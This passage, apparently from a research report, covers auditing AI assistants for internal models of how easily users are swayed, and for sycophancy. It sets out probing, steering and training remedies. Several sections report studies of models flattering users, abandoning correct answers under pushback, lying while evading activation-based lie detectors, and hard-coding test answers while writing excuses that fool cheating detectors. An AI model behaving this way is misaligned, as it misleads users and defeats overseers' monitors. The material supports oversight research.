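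### Reading activations and splitting the data

The auditor should record activations after the user's message and before the first word of the reply. Once the reply begins, the activations also reflect what the assistant has written, so a probe could identify gameable users just by detecting flattery in the reply.

She should also avoid asking the assistant about the user first. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking models to rate their own internal states changed the states that probes measured. Those questions were about the model rather than its user, but asking whether a user wants validation could likewise prompt the assistant to make an inference it would not otherwise have made. The designers of the user dashboard also trained probes that needed no question and used the activations at the end of the user's own message. These probes were slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%, but their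 figures are the relevant ones for an audit.

All conversations from one user must go into either the training data or the test data; otherwise the probe can learn to recognise individuals. The same applies to users that a language model created from one template. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further by testing each probe on a type of scenario absent from its training data, so that shared templates don't inflate the score.

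The auditor should use a separate train-test split for writing style. If GPT wrote the training users' messages, another model or real people should write the test users' messages. The auditor can also train a probe on users with explicit notes and test it on users whose susceptibility shows only in how they write, though many probes may fail this test.

The test data should include users who resemble gameable ones but aren't, such as someone who thanks the assistant warmly but wants criticism. Without them, a high score can be misleading. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that probes for malicious instructions flagged most harmless look-alikes, even though probes of the same type had scored 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out data.

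Those scores are *AUROC* values. A susceptibility probe's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen gameable user above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Comparing the model before and after feedback training

A probe fitted only to the finished assistant can't show where a representation came from. The auditor should therefore run the same conversations through the versions of the model from just before and after feedback training, and fit a separate probe to each. She should also apply the earlier version's probe, unchanged, to the later version.

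| New probe, before training | New probe, after training | Old probe, after training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Low | Training produced or strengthened the representation |
| High | High | High | The model already encoded the property, and training may have changed how it uses it |
| High | High | Low | Training moved an existing representation |

The conversations must be fixed transcripts. If each version writes its own side of the conversation, the later version may flatter users into revealing more about themselves, and the probe's score will rise because the text has changed.

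The result of a before-and-after comparison also depends on which version serves as "before". Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. Every base model already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source. The tendency to give up a correct answer when the user merely objected was largely absent from base models but present in every later version. An auditor who compares a base model with a finished assistant may therefore blame feedback training for behavior that an earlier stage of assistant training produced.

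Probes often keep working on new versions of the model they were trained on. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them to models derived from those bases. The direction separating harmful from safe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the main test changed by less than 0.03. This is partly because a 35° rotation leaves cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation along the old direction. A rotated direction is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a representation or gained a new one.

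Reinforcement learning may leave even smaller traces in a model's activations. In a preliminary check by Tsatsos, models trained by reinforcement learning alone had activations almost identical to those of their base models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 (1 means the same direction). Models trained to imitate a stronger model's answers had similarities of 0.79 to 0.96. Feedback training could therefore change how an assistant treats a small group of users while barely changing its activations averaged over all prompts.

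Behaviour can also change a lot while probe scores stay the same. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), training against sycophancy cut the sycophancy rate from 28% to 2% in one model and from 52% to 28% in another, but probes transferred between sycophancy and lying about equally well before and after. An unchanged susceptibility score would not show that feedback training had been harmless, because the model may have started to use an estimate it already had.

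Fitting a new probe each time guards against the opposite mistake. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes training that penalised a model for relying on a sycophancy direction. Sycophancy stopped rising, but a newly fitted probe could still detect it in the activations. If a company penalises a model using an old susceptibility probe and the probe's score falls, the training may have changed only the direction that the old probe measures.

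The last part of the comparison is a control run. Any further training may change a probe's score, so the auditor needs a second model trained in the same way on users who never reward flattery. The effect of gameable users is then

(after − before) with gameable users − (after − before) without them

Suppose accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.82 in the run with gameable users and from 0.70 to 0.75 in the control run. The effect is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07.

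One training run of each kind is not enough. Zhang and colleagues trained a model three times on a pool in which half the users wanted validation, changing only the random seed. The model's endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose by 11 points in one run and 21 in another. If probe scores vary as much between runs, a difference of 0.07 could easily be chance.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

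Is an accuracy of 0.82 high? In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg argues that a probe's score has no fixed meaning and should be compared with two reference points. The *floor* is what simple information, chosen in advance, can already predict. For a susceptibility probe, this is the wording-only baseline. The *ceiling* is the best that anyone could predict from everything the model received. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

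U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the accuracy ceiling is 0.90 and a probe scores 0.80. The probe closes half the gap between wording alone and the ceiling if wording alone gives an accuracy of 0.70, but it is no improvement if wording alone already gives 0.80.

A probe has little headroom over a wording-only classifier when the classifier already predicts well or when no method could. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues includes both cases. When users stated their goal, a wording-only classifier should do nearly as well as any probe. When the goal was hidden, the opening message gave only weak clues, so even a very good reader probably could not have predicted it well. Conversations in which the user's goal emerges gradually over several messages should leave more headroom than either.

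A probe's score can fall because the ceiling, the highest score the input allows, has fallen, even if the model's representation is no worse. Garg trained small models to combine the results of several scientific studies and probed them for a quantity they needed to weight the studies correctly. When the studies became noisier, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's score was therefore 78% of the way from floor to ceiling before the change and 82% after it. Similarly, if a susceptibility probe scores lower on first messages than on long conversations, the reason may be that first messages reveal less about the user.

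Noisy labels also lower the ceiling on a probe's score. With ten ratings of each framing, the ceiling for predicting g(u) was at most 44% of the variation. If wording explains 20% and the probe explains 30%, the probe captures at least 0.10/0.24, or about two fifths, of the explainable variation that wording misses. An auditor who assumed a ceiling of 100% would calculate 0.10/0.80, or one eighth.

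### What the wording already explains

Garg applied this test to Chen and colleagues' published user-attribute probes. The floor came from a classifier that saw only the words, word pairs and short strings of characters in each conversation. The last two columns give the accuracy of these probes with and without a question about the user.

| Attribute | Guessing | Wording alone | Probe, after a question | Probe, no question |
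|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every probe that followed a question scored within the margin of error of the wording-only classifier, and every probe without a question scored below it. U is not very useful here because the floor is so close to the ceiling. For gender, with the ceiling set to 1, the rounded scores give U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, but an error of 0.01 in the floor would change U to 0.14 or 0.33. Garg prefers to compare the raw scores.

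These accuracies don't establish that Llama-2 has a model of its user. Language models played the users and wrote each attribute into the conversation, so a classifier with no model of the user could identify the attribute by counting words. The probe may likewise be detecting those words from the activations.

The accuracies do not rule out a user model either. A chatbot that reads a message full of references to grandchildren and retirement may well infer that the user is old. A probe that reads this inference would be right about as often as a classifier that counts the words, because both rely on the same evidence. To tell whether a probe reads an inference or only the wording, researchers need conversations where the wording does not reveal the trait, or they need to intervene on the activations. The steering experiments do intervene on the activations, so they are better evidence of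 a user model than the probes' accuracy.

The comparison also shows how much a floor depends on the source of the data. Garg trained the wording-only classifier on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users played by Llama-2. Accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. The classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's way of portraying particular groups, such as old men or rich women.

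### Lowering the floor

An auditor can make wording less useful for telling the two groups apart by giving both the same words. Tsatsos used test prompts built this way, where "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not. For susceptibility, one user might write "I trust you more than my friends" and the other "I trust my friends more than you". A classifier that counts single words can't tell these sentences apart, but one that sees word pairs could, so the auditor needs many varied examples.

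The probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on those prompts, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on a second set from other sources. On the second set, they also flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but weren't. A susceptibility probe could make the same kind of mistake by flagging everyone who sounds needy.

Researchers can also test the probe on material where the clues from its training data don't apply. Garg did this with probes for whether a statement is true. Wording-only classifiers trained on comparisons between numbers did no better than guessing on Spanish–English translations (0.49), while the published probes reached 0.97. This result is much stronger evidence that the probes detect more than wording than a high score on familiar data would be. For susceptibility, a comparable result would be a probe trained on people seeking advice about smoking that also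 recognises gameable users who ask about politics.

A probe can easily beat a baseline built on word counts, because a language model also captures negation and irony. Any competent reader might notice that the café owner wants encouragement. The assistant from just before feedback training is a stricter baseline, because it processes the same text with nearly the same skill but has not yet been trained on users' approval. If a probe scores 0.85 on the new version and 0.84 on the old one, while word counts alone score 0.70, the probe's score probably reflects ordinary comprehension of the message, and there is little sign that feedback training taught the model to represent susceptibility.

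### When few users are gameable

A good score on a balanced test can turn into a poor record in use. Suppose a probe catches 90% of gameable users and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The share of its flags that are right depends on *p*, the share of users who are gameable:

0.90*p* / (0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

Among 10,000 users, this gives:

| Share gameable | Gameable users flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
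|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |

At 2%, nearly three in four flags are wrong, even though the probe has not changed. You would not see this from a headline score. If the probe's outputs follow a bell curve of the same width in each group, these error rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.98.

The 2% share comes from simulations, and no good estimate exists for any real service. The share probably differs between products and topics, so an auditor should report results for several values.

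If 2% of users are gameable, the probe would have to flag fewer than 1.9% of ordinary users, while still catching 90% of gameable ones, for half its flags to be correct. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but misses more gameable users. A slower second check on flagged conversations can also help. If it had the probe's current error rates and made its mistakes independently, 87% of the users flagged by both checks would be gameable. The real figure would be lower, because both checks use the same messages and would tend to make mistakes on the same people.

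Wrong flags matter less for the audit itself, because the auditor can choose equal numbers of gameable and ordinary users and test whether the model's activations separate them. The base rate matters when someone wants to act on individual flags, for example by giving flagged users extra protection, or to count gameable users in real traffic.

Counting is especially error-prone. If the probe flags a share *q* of all users, the estimated share of gameable users is

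*p* = (*q* − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

With 6.7% of users flagged, this gives an estimate that 2% are gameable. If the true false-alarm rate is 4% instead of 5%, the same flags imply 3.1%, and if it is 6%, they imply 0.8%. A rate measured on simulated users could easily be off by one percentage point, which would change the estimate by more than half.

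## Testing whether the belief drives the reply

A probe for g(u) can beat every baseline and still detect a signal that has no effect on the assistant's replies. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such a signal epiphenomenal. An auditor with a good probe must also change the estimate and check whether the framing of the reply changes.

### Adding, removing and swapping

Suppose the auditor has found a direction *v* (a list of numbers, scaled to length 1) that separates users who want validation from users who don't. She can add it to the model's activations *h* while the model answers:

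h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. If this makes the assistant praise the plan of someone it would otherwise have answered candidly, the direction can change the framing. The assistant may still not use it in normal conversations, because a large α can push activations far beyond anything a real user produces. The auditor should therefore compare α with the usual gap between the two groups of users.

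She can also remove the direction, by subtracting whatever the activations contain along it:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

If the café owner now gets the same candid reply as his matched counterpart, the assistant was relying on that part of its activations. If his reply doesn't change, the assistant may not use the signal, or it may hold the same information elsewhere.

Swapping, which researchers call *activation patching*, doesn't need a direction. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher saves an activation from the first prompt, then runs the second prompt with that activation in place of its own. If the model answers "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. An auditor can do the same with matched users. The swapped activation comes from a real conversation, so it is less likely to be outside the normal range.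 But it contains everything that differs between the two users at that point, including their mood and wording, so a swap can show where the difference is without identifying it.

### Locating personalisation in film recommendations

Yan and colleagues used both swapping and removal. They had GPT-4o write matched conversations with and without demographic cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, that all ended with the same request for five films. They then swapped activations at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time, and calculated how much of the cue's effect each layer could reproduce:

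share = 1 − D(swapped, cued) / D(neutral, cued)

Here D is the distance between two sets of probabilities for the next word. If a swap reduces the distance from 0.20 to 0.05, the layer reproduces 75% of the effect. In the ten layers that reproduced the most of the effect, the gap between cued and neutral activations correlated with how much the recommendations changed, with coefficients of up to 0.87.

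Removing the direction for race from Qwen3-8B reduced the share of films associated with a race by 13 percentage points in conversations that also contained age cues. Removing a random direction changed the share by 0.1 points. The 13-point reduction required an intervention five times as strong as the one that deletes a direction exactly. At that strength, a component of 3 becomes 3 − 5 × 3 = −12 instead of 0, so the intervention also pushes the model the opposite way.

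The removal was not always selective. On Mistral-7B, removing the direction for gender reduced gender-associated films by 17 points and left race-associated films almost unchanged, but on Qwen3-8B, films associated with race and with age fell together. Yan and colleagues also can't tell whether the models inferred anything about the user or just continued the topic.

### Why the outcome has to be the framing

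A model may use its estimate of a user to answer questions about the user but not to give advice. The easiest test of an intervention is to ask the model whether the user wants validation and see if its answer changes, but a changed answer wouldn't show that the model's advice changes too.

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, found a signal that affected replies to one kind of request but not another. They made models pick a side on 220 contested questions, then asked the models either to argue for a given side or to help a user who leaned towards one side think the question through. With both kinds of request, probes in three open models could detect whether the model agreed with the side in the prompt.

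Steering against that signal reversed the advice of two of the models. On a scale from −4 to +4, Qwen3.8-27B's support for its own side fell from +1.29 to −1.76. The same steering had almost no effect when the models were asked to argue for a given side. Auditors should therefore test interventions on the kinds of request where they are worried about flattery.

The interventions also had different effects. Steering changed the results, but at full strength it used three times the natural gap between agreement and disagreement. Deleting the direction changed nothing. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the models store the signal in several places, which would explain the difference but leaves open how much the signal contributes at its normal size. The signal also concerns the model's agreement with a position rather than an estimate of the user.

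Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing a susceptibility model. They steered the assumption that a user wants validation, along with related assumptions, and this changed the models' replies. Probes trained directly on sycophantic replies could also reduce sycophancy, but in the worst case they lowered a measure of overall quality by more than 50%, compared with about 10% for the assumption probes. Steering the assumptions had little effect on whether models corrected factual errors.

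This is good evidence that changing a model's supposed assumption about a user can change how it frames its replies. It doesn't show that the assumption explains why two users get different replies, because Cheng and colleagues steered the model on general sets of prompts and didn't compare matched users.

### Belief self-distillation

Holmov and colleagues looked for a representation of the user that researchers could both read and change. Their method, *belief self-distillation*, uses two copies of the same model, and training does not change the weights of either. The *teacher* receives a conversation, while the *student* receives only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether they trust AI.

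Training adjusts two matrices that connect the copies. Matrix A compresses the teacher's activation at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, called the user vector. Matrix B converts the user vector into a change to the student's activation:

v_user = A·h_teacher

h′_student = h_student + B·v_user

To get the right answers for training, Holmov and colleagues asked the same model each question with the conversation in view. They varied the wording and the order of the options, then averaged the model's probabilities. Training minimises the gap between these probabilities, *b*, and the student's, *b̂*:

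L = E[Σ b·log(b / b̂)]

The sum is over the possible answers, and the average is over conversations and attributes. Suppose the model with the conversation assigns an 80% probability to the user trusting AI, while the student assigns 50%. The loss is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. If the student's estimate rises to 70%, the loss falls to 0.03. The student doesn't receive the conversation, so its only information about this particular user comes from the 128 numbers.

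The method covered 13 attributes. Five were demographic: gender, continent, education, income and politics. The other eight included the user's intent, emotional state, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors, and whether the user was seeking truth, seeking confirmation or trying to persuade. Trust and confirmation-seeking are much more closely related to susceptibility than the attributes in the user dashboard. The data were about 58,000 conversations, 27,000 from real chatbot use and 31,000 adversarial prompts from a safety dataset.

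To change a belief, Holmov and colleagues took the average user vector for one value, such as "trusting", and subtracted the average for another, such as "skeptical". They added the result through B and checked whether the model's answer about the user flipped:

| Beliefs flipped by steering | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the user vector | 78% | 51% | 44% |
| With raw activations | 21% | 38% | 21% |
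| In a random direction | 13% | 27% | 15% |

Beliefs about trust in AI and tolerance of its errors were among the easiest to change, with flip rates of at least 86% in every model. Replacing B with a random matrix made steering less effective for 85 of the 86 belief changes tested on Llama, so the method had learned where to write a belief as well as how to summarise it.

Steering was less precise than the 78% suggests. When Holmov and colleagues targeted one attribute on Llama, the model's answers about the other twelve flipped 37% of the time. The directions for trusting AI, tolerating its errors, having benign intentions and being conversational were also nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. If steering an assistant towards "trusting" made it more agreeable, the cause might therefore be that it now represented the user's intentions as more benign. The training data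 may have contributed to this overlap, since more than half of the conversations were adversarial.

A user's supposed intent affects refusals, so at least one of these beliefs influences behaviour. The flip rates, however, come from multiple-choice questions about the user. Holmov and colleagues did not test whether changing trust or confirmation-seeking made the model's advice more flattering.

#### Stated traits and natural conversations

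In many experiments, researchers tell the model what the user is like. To test whether this is a good substitute for natural conversation, Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that combined a statement such as "I don't really trust AI answers" with an unrelated task. On Llama, these probes had an F1 score of 0.99 on similar prompts and 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would give about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the prompts with stated traits.

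Part of the drop may come from how the data was labeled. When users stated a trait, the label was what they had said, but in natural conversations it was the model's own answer about the user. Even so, auditors should train probes on natural conversations where they can, because a probe trained on users who call themselves gullible could easily miss people who reveal their gullibility indirectly.

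### Directions that can be read but do not steer

Sycophancy research has several examples of accurate probes that are poor tools for steering. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that answer a question correctly and then give in when the user expresses doubt. They first probed the *residual stream*, the running total of activations that every layer reads and adds to. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe distinguished dialogues where the model gave in from those where it held firm with 99.6% accuracy, but steering along its direction didn't help. Steering a small set of *attention heads*, the components that move information between words, worked better:

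| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Residual stream, probe's direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, probes' directions | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random directions | 45.1% | 42.7% |

On Llama, steering the residual stream reduced the rate, but steering in random directions reduced it slightly more. The apparent benefit of the attention-head probes also falls from 26.7 points to 17.7 when measured against random directions.

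The 99.6% may overstate how well the probe predicts that the model will give in. The labelled dialogues include the model's second answer, so the probe could be recognising an apology the model has already made. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) avoided this problem by reading the residual stream just before the second answer. The two models it tested, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, abandoned more than 40% of their correct answers under pushback.

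In a pilot with 52 dialogues about 13 questions, Aamir and Bin Adil found a direction with an AUROC of 0.81 on the data they had used to find it. Each activation contained 1,536 numbers, so a direction could separate 52 examples by luck. When they tested the method on questions it had not been fitted to, the score dropped to 0.53. With all their data, the best scores were 0.58 and 0.55. They shuffled the labels to set a threshold for chance, which was about 0.58 in both models. They had decided in advance that a usable direction needed a score of 0.70.

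The same method perfectly separated prompts with pushback from prompts without it, so it could find a direction when a strong one existed. Because the probes for giving in failed the 0.70 test, Aamir and Bin Adil did not try steering. Their result doesn't rule out a usable direction in larger models or in attention heads.

A probe can detect a real signal and still give a poor steering direction, because it uses anything that helps it predict, including parts of the activations that have little effect later in the model. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with large effects on later computation. Median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

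Steering can also work without using the model's normal mechanism. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two larger models along directions for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. These directions were not built to reduce sycophancy and were nearly perpendicular to one that was, yet they achieved 68% of that direction's effect on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen 3 32B. So if steering away from "wants validation" makes an assistant more candid, it may have made the assistant more critical in general without changing any estimate of the user.

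### Controls for a causal claim

An auditor needs to compare the direction she is testing with several random directions of the same size, because some models react to almost any added direction. On Qwen 3 32B, ten random directions reduced sycophancy on average, and their effects varied so much that the critical-role directions did only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations better. Kelkar and colleagues conclude that part of the effect on that model may not depend on which direction is used.

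She should also steer unrelated attributes, such as the user's gender or continent. If this changes flattery as much as steering the supposed susceptibility direction does, she has no evidence about susceptibility. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for steering replies towards one person's preferences, suggests also testing a direction taken from another user and the same direction with its sign reversed. Reversing a susceptibility direction should make the assistant more candid.

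The intervention should not reduce deserved praise. If it does, it may only have made the assistant colder to everyone. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that steering along a direction for sycophantic agreement changed sycophancy while barely affecting genuine agreement.

Fluency checks matter because a careless judge may score nonsense as an improvement, since it contains no flattery. When Pradhan and colleagues steered one model at full strength, about half of its replies became garbled. They excluded those replies and also tested half strength, where 96% of replies were usable and the change was in the same direction. A fluent reply can also change in tone without changing its position. In one example from Kelkar and colleagues, steering made Gemma write that it respectfully disagreed with the user, but its forced-choice answer to the same question didn't change. The auditor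 should therefore score both whether the reply includes the important facts and how warmly it presents them.

Finally, she should choose the direction, layer and strength on one set of requests and report results on another. With dozens of layers and several strengths to choose from, the best result on the first set will partly reflect luck.

### Reading the results together

In the table below, "probe" means that the probe beats the wording-only baseline, "intervention" means that changing the activations changes the framing more than the controls do, and "behaviour" means that matched users get different framings.

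| Probe | Intervention | Behaviour | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The estimate probably contributes to the difference in treatment |
| Yes | Yes | No | The estimate can affect replies, but normal differences between users are too small to do so, or something else cancels them |
| Yes | No | Yes | The difference has another cause, or the auditor chose a poor direction or layer |
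| Yes | No | No | The model registers the trait, with no sign that it matters |
| No | Yes | Yes | The probe missed the estimate, or the intervention changes framing by another route |
| No | Yes | No | The direction changes framing in general, with no sign of a susceptibility model |
| No | No | Yes | The assistant treats users differently for an unknown reason |
| No | No | No | No evidence of a susceptibility model, if the tests were sensitive enough to find one |

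When all three results are positive, swapping activations between matched users can show how much of the difference in treatment passes through a particular part of the model. Suppose an assistant flatters 45% of susceptible users and 5% of their matched counterparts. If replacing the susceptible users' activations with their counterparts' reduces the 45% to 15%, the swap removes 30 points of the 40-point gap, or three quarters of it. The auditor should let the model write the whole reply before scoring it. Yan and colleagues measured the effect of their swaps only on the next word, but an assistant that starts candidly can return to flattery later because it can still draw on the user's original message.

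## Limiting susceptibility models in training and in use

If an assistant adjusts its framing to how easily a user is swayed, its developer can change the training that rewards this or restrict what the finished assistant does. Changing the training addresses the cause, but it is expensive and can have side effects. Restricting the finished assistant is cheaper, but the tendency remains and may show again whenever a restriction fails.

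### Changing whose approval counts

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding approval, but deleting the users' scores may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with an outside model's rating. Filling half the pool with validation seekers still raised endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty, though by 13.1 percentage points rather than 17.4. The outside model could see the users' reactions, and its ratings correlated strongly with the emotion score (0.76). A rater meant to replace users' approval should therefore judge each reply without seeing how the user reacted.

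Developers who ignore users' reactions altogether lose information that raters don't have, such as whether the repaired code ran. They can instead wait before asking for feedback, for example by asking a few months later whether the advice helped. By then the café owner may have seen his first accounts. But if only one user in twenty answers, developers need twenty times as many conversations to collect the same number of ratings. Return visits are easier to record, but flattery may be one reason people come back.

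Developers can also change how much each person's approval counts. Giving every user the same total weight would cut the influence of the users who press the heart often in the earlier example from 17% to 2%, without requiring the developer to identify them. Removing gameable users from the pool would require identifying them, which means deliberately building a susceptibility model.

Reporting the mix of users takes little effort, and standard tests are a poor substitute for it. Zhang and colleagues made models 6 to 25 points more likely to endorse posters who were at fault, but the models' scores on an existing validation benchmark did not rise. The benchmark counts a warm reply as validation even if it tells the poster they were wrong, so it can't distinguish kindness from endorsement. A developer who changes the mix of users should test the model on cases where an honest reply has to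 criticise the user.

These changes address the reward itself. Adding safety data and filtering out harmful conversations left the reward unchanged, which may be why neither worked reliably in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

### Hiding users' traits during training

A model can't learn to target people it can't tell apart, so a developer could leave memories, profiles and past conversations out of feedback training. Whether this helps depends on how common gameable users are. In the earlier example, ordinary users gave candour 0.7 and flattery 0.4, while gameable users gave them 0.3 and 0.9. The average rewards are then:

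| Gameable users | Candour to all | Flattery to all | Perfect targeting | Flattered if traits are visible | Flattered if traits are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.692 | 0.410 | 0.704 | 2% of users | Nobody |
| 20% | 0.620 | 0.500 | 0.740 | 20% of users | Nobody |
| 40% | 0.540 | 0.600 | 0.780 | 40% of users | Everyone |

Hiding the traits protects everybody in the first two rows, but in the last it exposes the other 60% to flattery they don't like. The result depends on each group's share of ratings, so a group of 2% could change it if its members rated 24.5 times as often as other users.

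The switch is abrupt here because the assistant has only two policies. In the other example, where the assistant estimates the chance that a user is in the right, the threshold for endorsement falls gradually as the share of validation seekers grows, and a 2% share lowers it only from 0.60 to 0.594. Hiding users' traits is therefore a good remedy when gameable users are rare but a bad one when they are common, so a developer has to estimate their share before choosing it.

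The developer also can't hide the message the assistant has to answer. When Williams and colleagues gave both groups identical openings and no notes, their model still learned to use what users wrote later. A model might even learn to infer susceptibility from messages during training and then apply the same rule to memories once the product supplies them, though nobody appears to have tested this.

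### Removing the incentive to influence the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training a system so that it gains nothing from influencing a chosen part of the world. They call that part *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are one example. The method has four steps:

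1. Draw a causal diagram of the routes from the system's action *a* to its reward, and mark the delicate part, *Z*.
2. Choose a default action *ā* that the designers trust, and estimate how *Z* would have turned out after it.
3. Calculate the reward for each possible action as if *Z* had turned out that way, whatever the action would really have done to it.
4. Train the system on this calculated reward.

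Ordinary training maximises U(a, Z(a)), where U is the reward and Z(a) is the state of the delicate part after action a. The *path-specific objective* is U(a, Z(ā)), which replaces Z(a) with the state that would follow a baseline action ā. The action a can still raise the reward in other ways, but not by changing Z.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but someone is standing on it, beside a river. An agent with the ordinary objective pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific objective calculates reward as if the person were still on the path, so the short path is worth nothing and the agent takes the long one. If the agent knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short path. The method therefore removes the agent's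 incentive to cause a change without requiring it to prevent or ignore one. The penalty on preference shifts in recommender systems, by contrast, discourages the shift itself.

For the café owner, the delicate part might be his mood. Suppose his approval is the sum of what he gives for useful advice and what he gives for feeling better, with candour as the default:

| | For useful advice | For feeling better | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
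|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Candour | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Flattery earns the higher reward under the ordinary scheme but not under the path-specific one. This result depends heavily on what the designers mark as delicate. If they marked only the user's long-term beliefs, flattery would keep its advantage, because it works on a liking for praise that he already has.

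A thumbs-up for a flattering reply combines the user's opinion of the reply with the effect of being cheered up by it. To separate the two, the developer has to estimate how the user would have rated the reply if it had not cheered him up. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't in general identify such effects beyond a single step, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions. A simulator good enough for this would itself be a detailed model of what pleases each user.

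They tested the method in a toy news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' preferences as delicate but allowing the system to try to influence their loyalty to the service. They estimated the "natural" preferences by simulating random recommendations, by using a simple rule, or by holding preferences at their starting values. All three approaches slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

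Preferences still drifted, even with random recommendations, because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that influence is unlikely to do harm when the system has no incentive to exert it. Someone in a mental-health crisis may not be stable in this sense, and an assistant with no incentive to influence them could still say the wrong thing.

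### Why penalising a probe can backfire

A developer with a working susceptibility probe could penalise the assistant during training whenever the probe fires. The risk is that the assistant learns to avoid triggering the probe but still treats users differently based on how easily they are swayed.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this risk with a lie detector that read a model's activations. Their labelling scheme gave a truthful reply 1 point, a lie that the detector missed 2 points, and a lie that it caught −1. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, lying earns

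2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

on average, which is less than honesty earns once *t* is above one third. But *t* is not fixed, because the model can search for lies that the detector misses. Under GRPO, where models learn from their own varied replies, some ended up lying more than 85% of the time while evading the detector. Others became honest when the detector caught enough lies or when training penalised them strongly enough for drifting from the original model. Training on fixed pairs of replies, which allows less searching, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

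In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could cheat on by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The models could evade a cheating detector in two ways. Their activations could change so that cheating no longer triggered it, or they could write different text, usually by adding a justification for the cheat. The activations changed through ordinary drift during reinforcement learning, whether or not the models were penalized for triggering the detector. The penalty encouraged only the justifications.

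This is because the penalty lowers a finished reply's reward, but training doesn't backpropagate through the detector to the activations that triggered it. An assistant trained this way might therefore learn to write better excuses for its flattery. The models in the therapy simulations already wrote such excuses without any penalty.

Under GRPO, penalizing a susceptibility probe's reading has no effect if the probe reads the activations before the reply begins. The reading is then the same for every reply to a given message, and GRPO compares those replies with one another, so the penalty cancels out. The developer would have to adjust the weights directly to lower the reading, which does put optimization pressure on the activations. In a similar experiment with a sycophancy direction, a newly fitted probe could still detect sycophancy afterwards.

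There is also evidence that training on a probe does not always destroy its signal. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) used probes to make a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model less toxic. When the model was trained on pairs of replies, using probes preserved their accuracy better than using a separate text classifier did, and refitting the probes afterwards often recovered similar accuracy. The result may not apply to susceptibility, which is harder to see in a user than toxicity is in a reply. A cautious developer would keep some probes and the matched-user tests out of training, since a measure used in training is no longer an independent check.

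### Limits on memory and profiles

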